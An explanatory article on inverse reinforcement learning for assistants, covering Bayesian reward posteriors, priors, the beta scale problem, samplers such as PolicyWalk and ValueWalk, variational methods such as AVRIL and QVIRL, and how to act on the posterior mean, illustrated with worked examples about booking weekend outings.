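# Using inverse reinforcement learning to assist people: reward posteriors and how questions and advice refine them

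## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why would an assistant use it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine learning problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a numerical measure of success, called the reward, and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. IRL inverts this by inferring the reward from behaviour. An assistant, such as a kitchen robot or a program that books travel, could use IRL to learn what a person wants when they haven't stated it, and then plan its help accordingly.

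### A Saturday as a decision process

Most IRL methods describe behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), as Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An MDP is a model of sequential choice with five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount rate.

Ruth's current state is being at home on a Saturday morning. Her two possible actions are to spend the morning on a slow train to a lake, or to stay in and walk to a nearby museum after lunch. The transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, given the current state and action. If she takes the train, the afternoon at the lake will be dry with probability 0.8 and wet with probability 0.2. The reward function specifies how good each state or action is for her. Say the train ride is worth −4, a dry afternoon at the lake 10, a wet one 0, the museum 2,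 and the morning at home 0. The discount rate, γ, reduces the value of later rewards. At 0.9 per half-day, an afternoon reward counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward in the morning.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. To find the best one, a planner works out the Q-value of each action, meaning the expected total discounted reward of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

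Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability, and the maximum picks the best action a′ available there. The lake is worth −4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 3.2 and the museum 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so Ruth should take the train. If she went to the museum instead, her regret would be 1.4, which is the value lost by following that policy instead of the best policy for the true reward. With a discount rate of 0.6, the museum becomes the better choice, at 1.2 against 0.8 for the lake, because the tedious train ride comes before the pleasure.

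### Running the problem backwards

Now suppose that an assistant has seen Ruth take the train. It knows the timetable and the weather odds, but none of her rewards, so it has to infer what she likes from her choice.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of the environment. Later work still uses this definition. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published three algorithms for the task. They also noted that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, a difficulty the field still faces. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits perfectly because it makes every action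 equally good.

Control engineers trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Economists independently developed much the same mathematics to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices and then predict how those people would respond to a new tax or price (Rawat and Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

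### Why the person does not simply write the reward down

Ruth would probably struggle to give the numbers herself, because she would have to say how many hours on a train a dry afternoon is worth, and few people think about their weekends that way. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give the example of an architect designing a house for new clients. The architect knows how to design houses, but the goal for this house is "tacit and complex", so the architect cannot describe it accurately to an assistant. Chess is a misleading example because its rewards are unusually easy to specify. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a program can train on those values. Rawat and Rust contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no obvious reward formula.

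People who do write rewards down often get them wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Specialists struggle too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the teams behind eight papers on self-driving cars all described adjusting their rewards by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A research team can run those trials in a simulator, but each trial would take up one of Ruth's Saturdays.

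### Why copying is not enough

An assistant could also imitate people without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, treats each recorded pair of state and action as a training example and fits a policy that reproduces them. It takes little computation because it needs no model of how the world responds to actions, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes it as the more efficient choice when imitation is the only aim. However, the policy has no examples to follow in states that the record does not cover, and one small mistake can be enough to lead it into such a state. This mismatch between the recorded states and those the policy reaches is known as distributional shift, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes it as the method's fundamental problem.

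People tend to want help in exactly such states. Suppose the railway closes the line for repairs the following Saturday, and Ruth has to choose between a crowded open-air market and a silent library reading room, both ten minutes away on foot. A policy copied from her trip to the lake gives no basis for choosing between them, but a reward function that covers fresh air, noise and travel time still applies, and the assistant only has to compute new Q-values.

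The largest published application of IRL relies on this advantage. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used recorded trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, scenery and so on. This gave them a reward for every stretch of road, which an ordinary route-finding program can use for any destination. In its simplest tabular form, such a reward needs one number for each pair of road segment and turn. A copied policy would need a separate set of those numbers for every possible destination, on a network of some 200 million segments. Worldwide, the proposed route exactly matched the one the traveller took on about 50% of driving trips, up from about 43% under a hand-designed scoring rule. These matches are only indirect evidence of what drivers wanted.

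Learning a person's reward also lets the assistant do better than that person. Perhaps Ruth takes the train, a ride worth −4 to her, because she has never heard of the direct bus, which is worth −1. A policy cloned from her behavior books the train, for an outing worth 3.2, while a planner that knows her reward and the bus timetable finds an outing worth 6.2. Syed and Schapire showed in 2007 that a learner can sometimes find a policy that outperforms the human's, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes.

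All of this depends on inferring something close to the right reward, which a good fit to past behaviour does not guarantee. In a counterexample from Rawat and Rust, the reward is the logarithm of the probability with which a person chooses each action. This reward reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, but it can predict the wrong behaviour once the transition probabilities change. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make a similar point about travel research in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. A reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict what drivers will do after a road closes.

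Some researchers would therefore avoid inferring rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that a slightly wrong reward can lead an assistant to do direct harm, and proposes that the assistant instead increase the person's influence over what happens next. That protects Ruth against some bad guesses. It seems less useful when she wants one outing booked, since booking anything rules out the alternatives, and the assistant still needs some idea of which ones she would miss.

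### Learning the reward and learning to act

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes two reasons to infer a reward, which call for different measures of success. In reward learning, the goal is to learn the reward itself, as when a biologist models how animals learn or an economist studies what car buyers value. The natural measure of error is then the distance between the estimated and true reward values. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is a means of choosing actions, so the measure is regret, which the paper calls policy loss.

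Ruth's outing shows that the error in a reward estimate can differ greatly from the value lost by acting on it. If the assistant estimates the dry lake at 20 when the true value is 10, it still books the lake and her regret is zero. If it gets everything right except the train ride, which it puts at −6 instead of −4, the error is only 2, but the lake now appears to be worth 1.2 against the museum's 1.8. The assistant therefore books the museum, and Ruth loses 1.4. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring lost value largely for this reason. Earlier, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) had presented an algorithm that performs close to the expert's level even though it may never recover the expert's reward.

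An assistant infers a person's reward in order to act on it, but it should not adopt that reward as its own. For example, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, nobody wants the robot to want coffee. Its objective should be for the person to do well according to their own reward, which the robot learns more about over time.

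### From a single guess to a distribution

Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, an assistant that settles on one of them is discarding information about how unsure it ought to be. Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. Their method, Bayesian IRL, has three ingredients. The prior is the probability of each candidate reward before the assistant has seen anything. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were the true one. The posterior is the probability of each candidate after the observation, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

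posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

where the sign ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant considers three explanations of Ruth's trip. She may love the outdoors, which is the true explanation. She may want quiet, which she gets at the lake in any weather but not in a museum that is packed on Saturdays. Or she may care mainly about short journeys, in which case taking the train that morning was out of character.

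| Candidate reward | Train ride | Dry lake | Wet lake | Museum | Q-value of lake | Q-value of museum | Chance she picks the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | −4 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Quiet | −4 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Short journeys | −5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last column gives the likelihood under the Boltzmann-rational model of choice, in which people usually take the better action but sometimes slip. We have no reason to favour any candidate, so each has a prior of one third. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling gives posteriors of roughly 44% for outdoors, 44% for quiet and 11% for short journeys. A second Saturday at the lake would cut short journeys to 3%. Outdoors and quiet would stay level however many lake trips followed, because both predict the trips equally well.

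So when the railway closes and the choice is between the market and the reading room, the assistant has a well-founded posterior but still does not know which to book. It can use the posterior to book whichever outing looks better on average. It can first ask Ruth a question, such as whether crowds bother her, and use the answer to improve the posterior. Or it can suggest an outing and let her choose, since she can quickly turn down a bad suggestion, as De Peuter and Kaski point out.

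## How does observed behaviour become a probability distribution over rewards?

Ruth's posterior depended on one column of numbers, the chance that she would pick the lake under each candidate reward. Those chances come from a formula that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, and the newest Bayesian methods still use it. The formula is based on two assumptions about the person.

### From one choice to a posterior

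The first assumption is that the person is trying to maximise total reward. This excludes someone who boards a random train to find out where it goes, since that choice reveals little about what they already like. The second is that the person follows a stationary policy, meaning the chance of each action depends only on the current state. If Ruth alternates between the lake and the museum for variety, her policy is not stationary unless the state includes last week's outing.

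If people seek reward, they should be likelier to take actions with higher Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir therefore make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the action's Q-value under the candidate reward R. Dividing by the sum over all the available actions gives a probability:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on β and the gap between the actions' Q-values. Ruth's gap of 1.4 and a β of 1 give the 0.8 in her table.

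A stationary policy makes the choices independent of one another once R is fixed. The likelihood of a whole record D, with n pairs of states and actions, is then a product:

P(D | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

A complete calculation would also include the chance of reaching each state, such as the probability of rain. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, show that these terms cancel out of the posterior, because the weather odds are the same whatever the person likes. Bayes' rule then multiplies the likelihood by the prior, P(R), and divides by the total, P(D):

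P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

### A museum, a park and a crowd

Omar has a free afternoon in the city, and an assistant will book outings for him. Each outing is a single step with no later consequences, so its reward is also its Q-value. The assistant considers three candidate rewards.

| Outing | A: likes museums, crowds do not matter | B: prefers parks | C: likes museums, cannot bear crowds |
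|---|---|---|---|
| Large crowded museum | 10 | 2 | −20 |
| Small quiet museum | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Park | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The assistant has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts at one third. It then sees Omar choose the small museum when the only alternative is the park. With β at 0.5, the likelihood under A is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)), or 20.1 / 22.8, which is 0.881. Under B the two values are swapped, so the likelihood is 0.119. C assigns both outings the same values as A, so its likelihood is also 0.881. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.294, 0.040 and 0.294. Dividing each by their sum, 0.627, gives posteriors of 0.468 for A, 0.063 for B and 0.468 for C.

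As with Ruth's trips to the lake, seeing Omar repeat his choice would not help us decide between the two leading candidates, A and C. They differ only about the large museum, which he has not had the chance to choose.

The options a person turns down affect the likelihood through the sum in the denominator. Suppose Omar had picked the small museum with all three outings available. Under A he would have passed up something he likes better, so the likelihood drops to 0.117. It is 0.107 under B and still 0.881 under C. The posterior would then be 0.106 for A, 0.096 for B and 0.797 for C, so his choice would be strong evidence that he dislikes crowds.

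The 2007 paper misses this effect because it treats the denominator as a constant and drops it. This doesn't change the result for the choice between the small museum and the park, because the denominator is 22.8 under every candidate reward. But when all three outings are available, dropping the denominator still gives 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468, the same probabilities as without the large museum. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the 2007 likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They calculate the denominator separately for each state and each candidate reward, and later methods do the same.

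### What different priors assume

With hundreds of states, there are too many candidate reward functions to list by hand. Ramachandran and Amir instead give each state its own unknown reward and, when they know nothing more, draw each reward independently from the same distribution. The shape of that distribution reflects an assumption about how rewards are spread across states. The last column below illustrates this for two states by comparing rewards of 9 and 1 with rewards of 5 and 5.

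| Prior | Density of a reward r, up to a constant | What it assumes | Probability density of (9, 1) relative to (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 between −Rmax and Rmax | Any value in the range is equally plausible | 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | exp(−r² / 2σ²) | Most rewards are close to zero and large ones are very rare | 0.53 |
| Laplace | exp(−\|r\| / 2σ) | Most rewards are close to zero, but a few may be large | 1 |
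| Beta, Rmax = 10 | 1 / √((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)) | Rewards cluster at the two ends of the range | 2.8 |

The Gaussian prior favours spreading reward evenly across states, while the Beta prior favours concentrating it, which suits planning problems where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little. The Laplace prior favours neither, because its density depends only on the sum of the absolute rewards. If the assistant knows the person's complete policy and that policy is optimal, the most probable reward in Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior is the one that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns.

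A prior can also link the rewards of different states. Ramachandran and Amir tested this on simulated adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. States that differ in one detail often have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it makes no difference whether the door is locked. The researchers encoded this similarity with an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that relates the values of neighbouring points, and recovered the rewards significantly better than with uniform or Gaussian priors.

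An assistant for Omar could base its prior on other visitors. If 60% of them preferred parks and the rest were split equally between A and C, the same museum choice would give B a probability of 0.169 instead of 0.063. The prior matters less as the assistant observes more choices, but only between candidates that predict different choices. If the assistant initially thought A twice as likely as C, that ratio would stay the same after any number of choices between the small museum and the park, because A and C predict the same choices there.

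### Strength of preference and reliability of choice

The likelihood contains β and the Q-values only as a product, so doubling every number in Omar's table and halving β to 0.25 leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore behave exactly like one with mild preferences who chooses carefully, and we cannot distinguish them by observing more behaviour.

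Economists meet the same problem in the logit model, which has the same form. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, explains that data identify only the product of the scale and the utility coefficients, so researchers commonly set the scale to 1. He warns that the scale still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state does not change the choice probabilities, so choices don't reveal the level of the values either.

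The missing scale may not matter much for planning. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the ranking of all policies, so an assistant with the right reward at the wrong scale will still pick the best plan. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) accordingly finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β, whereas even a small error in the discount rate can lead to a wrong reward.

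However, Skalse and Abate's framework mainly describes what a learner converges to with unlimited data. With one observation and a fixed set of candidates, β determines how much that observation counts. After Omar's single choice, the probability that he prefers parks is 0.25 if β is 0.1, 0.063 if β is 0.5 and less than 0.001 if β is 2. An assistant that overrates Omar's reliability will rule out a preference for parks much too soon. The scale also matters when an assistant weighs Omar's wishes against someone else's, because it needs to know how much each of them cares.

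A prior can set the scale of the rewards, which behaviour alone cannot. For instance, a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 5 makes rewards in the hundreds implausible, so a large β has to explain very consistent choices. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also give β its own prior, a gamma distribution, and infer β and the reward together. Their estimate of β still depends on both priors, because the data constrain only the product of β and the reward.

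### Why the computation is hard

Omar's Q-values come directly from the table, but Ruth's had to be calculated because the value of boarding the train depended on what might happen at the lake. In a larger problem, changing the reward of one state can change the Q-values of every state from which the person could reach it. The assistant therefore has to solve a planning problem before it can compute the likelihood of even one candidate reward.

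There are also far too many candidates to try. Ten states with whole-number rewards from −10 to 10 allow about 17 trillion, and Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on problems with up to 1,000 states. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples candidates instead of evaluating them all. The sampler repeatedly proposes a random move from one candidate to another, then accepts or rejects it so that, in the long run, it visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability.

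In Omar's case, a sampler at A might propose a move to B. B's posterior probability is 0.135 times A's, so the sampler accepts about one such proposal in seven. It always accepts a move from B to A. After many steps, it has spent about 47% of its time at A, 47% at C and 6% at B. The total P(D), which is very hard to compute in large problems, cancels out of every ratio.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces the planning by reusing its previous answer:

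1. It starts from a random reward on a grid of possible rewards and computes the best policy for it.
2. It picks a neighbouring reward on the grid and evaluates the current policy under it. This is cheap, because the Q-values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards.
3. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes, it updates the policy, starting from the old one. Otherwise it keeps the policy.
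4. It accepts or rejects the new reward according to the ratio of posterior probabilities, and returns to step 2.

Most small changes in reward don't change the best policy. If the sampler lowers the value of Ruth's train ride from −4 to −5, the lake is still worth 2.2 against the museum's 1.8, so the old policy is still optimal. At −6 the museum becomes better and the policy has to change, but a few rounds of improvement are usually enough to update it. The method then averages the samples it has collected, because a policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the lowest expected regret over the posterior.

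Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires a uniform prior and a maximum reward that shrinks as states are added. Rescaling a reward does not change the best policy, so they regard the shrinking as harmless, but with β fixed, smaller rewards bring all the choice probabilities closer together, as a lower β would. The guarantee therefore covers cases where behaviour shifts the posterior only moderately, which are the easiest to sample.

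The experimental evidence on the 2007 method is mixed. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random decision problems, using simulated demonstrators that either had not finished learning or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. It substantially outperformed Ng and Russell's algorithm, both in the accuracy of the inferred reward and in the value lost by acting on it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later tested their own implementation of the 2007 method on random problems and mazes. Its results depended heavily on the starting point and were only slightly better than it. Their own sampler, which also infers β, produced policies that consistently beat the demonstrator's. They suspect that the older method did poorly because its prior was very restrictive.

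### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk still has to replan whenever the best policy changes. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out which reward would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

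This is the Q-value equation with the reward moved to the left-hand side. Suppose the sampler proposes Q-values of 3.2 for taking the train, 10 for a dry afternoon at the lake and 0 for a wet one. The reward for taking the train is then 3.2 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = −4. This calculation requires no planning. The sampler computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards, with a correction factor for the change of variables.

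The calculation also has a gradient, which shows how the posterior changes with each Q-value. ValueWalk uses this in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the gradient to distant but still plausible candidates. PolicyWalk moves in small steps, so consecutive samples are nearly identical and add little information. Bajgar and colleagues therefore compared the methods by time per effective sample, which corrects for this repetition. They tested on gridworlds, simple simulated maps on which an agent moves from square to square.

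| Number of states | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. As the middle column shows, better sampling makes PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest map, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly, so the extra speed did not appear to reduce accuracy.

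On the same small map, the demonstrator always headed for a square that ended the episode and had a true reward of 10. ValueWalk's full posterior also included mildly negative values for that square, but only when other squares were negative too. A person may hurry to the exit because something good is there or because staying is unpleasant, and the recorded behaviour fits both explanations.

ValueWalk also works when the states are continuous, such as a vehicle's position and speed. It then samples the parameters of a function that computes Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. It reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than the fastest earlier Bayesian method, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train, while the earlier method took 1 to 5 minutes.

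### Trading accuracy for speed

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces that faster method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning). It is designed for problems such as intensive care, where nobody can try out treatments on patients to see what happens. In complex settings, solving one planning problem can mean training a neural network for hours, and a sampler that plans for every candidate reward would have to solve thousands of these problems.

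AVRIL uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the computer adjusts their parameters until they are as close as possible to the true posterior. One neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward in each state, while another gives a single set of Q-values. Training maximises the sum of three terms:

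log-likelihood of the actions − distance of the rewards from the prior + λ × log-probability of the rewards implied by the Q-values

The third term keeps the two networks consistent, and the designer sets its weight, λ. Without this term, the rewards would have no connection with the behaviour. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts AVRIL to training language models, points out that the likelihood term is not conditioned on the reward, although standard variational inference requires this, so the behaviour informs the reward only indirectly. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call learning a single policy alongside a distribution over rewards "theoretically suspect", since each reward has its own Q-values.

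AVRIL nevertheless imitates well. Chan and van der Schaar used it to predict, from hospital records, whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and whether they would give antibiotics. It predicted the doctors' decisions more accurately than the other methods tested. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense.

AVRIL loses much of the information about uncertainty. Omar's posterior gives almost equal probability to two very different values for the large museum, 10 and −20. A single set of Q-values can hold only one of them, and because the outing is a single step, the third term pulls the reward distribution towards that number. The assistant could then become confident about which value is right without any evidence. The weight λ affects this unpredictably. On a nine-square map, researchers who later tested AVRIL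 found that raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the uncertainty almost to nothing in eight squares, while lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

### Approximating the Q-values without losing the uncertainty

Those tests come from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), which introduces QVIRL, a method that combines ValueWalk's use of Q-values with the speed of variational inference. A neural network gives a mean and a standard deviation for every Q-value, along with coordinates that determine how strongly any two Q-values are correlated.

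The correlations matter because behaviour constrains the differences between Q-values much more than the individual values. An assistant may be sure that Omar prefers the small museum to the park without knowing how much he enjoys either. If it treated the two values as independent, it would have to be uncertain about the difference too.

Two steps of the calculation have no exact solution. The first is in the reward formula, which contains the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses a 1961 approximation by Charles Clark, which takes the maximum of two values at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The second is the likelihood, which averages the choice probability over all the plausible Q-values. QVIRL approximates this average by reducing the gap between two actions' Q-values,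 with a larger reduction when the gap is more uncertain. For example, with β at 0.5 and a known gap of 4, the better action has a probability of 0.88. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4, the probability falls to about 0.79.

Bajgar and colleagues checked the result on 100 randomly generated gridworlds of 64 squares, giving each method five short demonstrations and using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. In the table, a return of 0 corresponds to acting at random and 100 to the best possible policy.

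| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Average log density of the true reward | Return of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | −2.43 | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | −2.44 | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −7.57 | −22 |

QVIRL's 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time, as well-calibrated intervals should. AVRIL's intervals miss it almost half the time, even though AVRIL had knowledge of the map and its λ was tuned on separate examples. QVIRL is less accurate about unlikely outcomes. Policies optimised for the worst tenth of the posterior scored 50 on that measure with QVIRL and 62 with ValueWalk.

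These conditions were favourable because the simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, QVIRL knew their β, and its prior matched the distribution that generated the rewards. The figures therefore measure how well QVIRL approximates the correct posterior, and they are not evidence that the formula describes people.

QVIRL also scales to much larger problems. In a spacecraft-landing task and a simulated motorway, it approached expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behaviour cloning or IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. Its results also varied less between runs, although the other methods caught up as demonstrations accumulated. QVIRL was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, which it did in two Atari games. With 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders,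 against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. It plays about as well as IQ-Learn and also provides a posterior, which an assistant can use to decide what to ask next. Nobody has a reference posterior for these games, so QVIRL's calibration there is unknown.

Training QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the smaller problems. On a graphics processor, it took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. QVIRL shares some of AVRIL's difficulties. In continuous problems it also needs a weight set by hand, which in this case balances the prior against the likelihood. Its Gaussian distributions have a single peak, so they would represent Omar's opinion of the large museum as one broad hump. The hump would be highest somewhere between −20 and 10, where there are no likely candidates.

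The designer also has to choose β in advance. Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice by pairing demonstrators at four levels of reliability with learners that assumed each of those levels. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed less reliability than the demonstrator actually had.

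## How should an assistant act when it can learn nothing more?

Omar's assistant has a posterior of 0.468 for A, 0.063 for B and 0.468 for C, and must now book his afternoon. Suppose it cannot ask him anything and will not see how he reacts. It can still calculate each outing's average reward by weighting its reward under each candidate by that candidate's probability. The last column uses unrounded probabilities.

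| Outing | Reward under A (0.468) | Reward under B (0.063) | Reward under C (0.468) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large crowded museum | 10 | 2 | −20 | −4.56 |
| Small quiet museum | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Park | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.25 |

The assistant should book the small museum, even though it is only the second-best outing if A is true.

An assistant that acted only on the most likely reward could do much worse. If its prior had favoured A over C by even one percentage point, A would be the most probable candidate, and the assistant would book the large museum, the best outing under A. If C were true, Omar would then get −20 instead of 6. An assistant that averages over the candidates would book the large museum only if A were more than 6.5 times as likely as C, because the booking gains 4 if A is true and loses 26 if C is.

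### Why the mean reward is enough

Omar's outings are single steps, so the assistant has only three averages to calculate. Longer problems have too many policies to evaluate one by one under every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, given a probability distribution over reward functions, the policy with the lowest expected regret is the optimal policy for the mean reward, so the assistant can average the rewards first and then plan once.

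The proof works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. A policy gives each state a weight, which is the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. If Ruth takes the train, the ride has a weight of 1, the dry lake 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the wet lake 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Multiplying these weights by her rewards and adding the results gives −4 + 0.72 × 10 + 0.18 × 0 = 3.2, the same Q-value as before. The weights depend on the timetable and the weather but not on what she likes, so they are the same for every candidate reward.

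In general, the values of a policy π satisfy V = R + γTV, where T holds the transition probabilities under π. Solving for V gives V = (I − γT)⁻¹R. Each row of that inverse matrix is a list of weights, w(s, π), for one starting state s. The rest of the proof takes three lines, with R̄ standing for the mean reward and V* for the value of the best policy:

1. Average value of π: E[w(s, π) · R] = w(s, π) · E[R] = the value of π under R̄
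2. Expected regret of π: E[V*(s, R)] − the value of π under R̄
3. The first term in line 2 is the same for every π, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one with the highest value under R̄.

For Omar, the first term is 7.87, the average reward he would get if the assistant knew the truth and always booked his favourite outing. Subtracting each outing's expected value gives an expected regret of 2.13 for the small museum, 5.62 for the park and 12.43 for the large museum. Even the small museum, the best booking, loses about 2 on average because the assistant does not know which candidate is true.

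*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument to show when uncertainty is harmless. Regret is never negative, so if average regret is zero, the mean-reward policy must be optimal for every reward function that is still possible. For instance, if Ruth's assistant had ruled out a preference for short journeys, it could book the lake rather than the museum without finding out whether she loves the outdoors or wants quiet.

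### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that the assistant will get no more information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this explicit by dividing their problem into a learning phase and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. In their example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes many more. The person's preference, θ, runs from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter), and every value is equally likely at first. If the person makes two staples, which people do only when θ is below 1/3, the robot's mean estimate of θ becomes 1/6. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At that mean, these options are worth 75, 15 and 50, so it makes 90 staples. A robot that expected to see the person's reaction might do better to make some of each first.

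The theorem also assumes that only the average matters. Ramachandran and Amir state it for p-norms, a family of ways to combine the regret from different starting states, but their proof works only for a simple sum or a single starting state. The other p-norms are not linear, so averaging the rewards first can give a different answer.

The designer must also fix a common scale for the candidate rewards in advance, because rescaling one candidate and its β can change the assistant's choice without changing the posterior. If we multiply all of A's values by ten and divide β by ten for that candidate alone, its posterior probability stays at 0.468. But the mean reward becomes 37.6 for the large museum and 31.0 for the small one, so the assistant books the large one.

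### The mean or the most probable reward?

Choi and Kim (2011) object in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the mean reward can lead to a policy that contradicts the observed behaviour. In their example, five states in a row have true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The best policy is to choose the first action everywhere, and the learner sees the demonstrator do so in every state. The learner already knows that the three middle rewards are zero and has to infer only the two at the ends.

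The policy for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state even when the prior is centred on the true rewards, and in two states when the prior is uniform. The posterior includes many rewards under which some of the observed actions were mistakes, and these shift the mean away from the rewards that fit all the actions. Choi and Kim propose using the most probable reward instead, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which gives the correct policy in both cases.

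This example is consistent with the theorem, because the mean-reward policy has the lowest regret averaged over all the rewards in the posterior, whereas Choi and Kim judge it by one of them. If people make mistakes, an assistant should sometimes act against the choices it observed. For example, if nine in ten visitors preferred parks, B would still have a probability of 55% after a single choice of the small museum, and the park would have the higher mean reward, at 4.2 against 3.8. Since B would also be the most probable reward, the MAP estimate would contradict that choice too.

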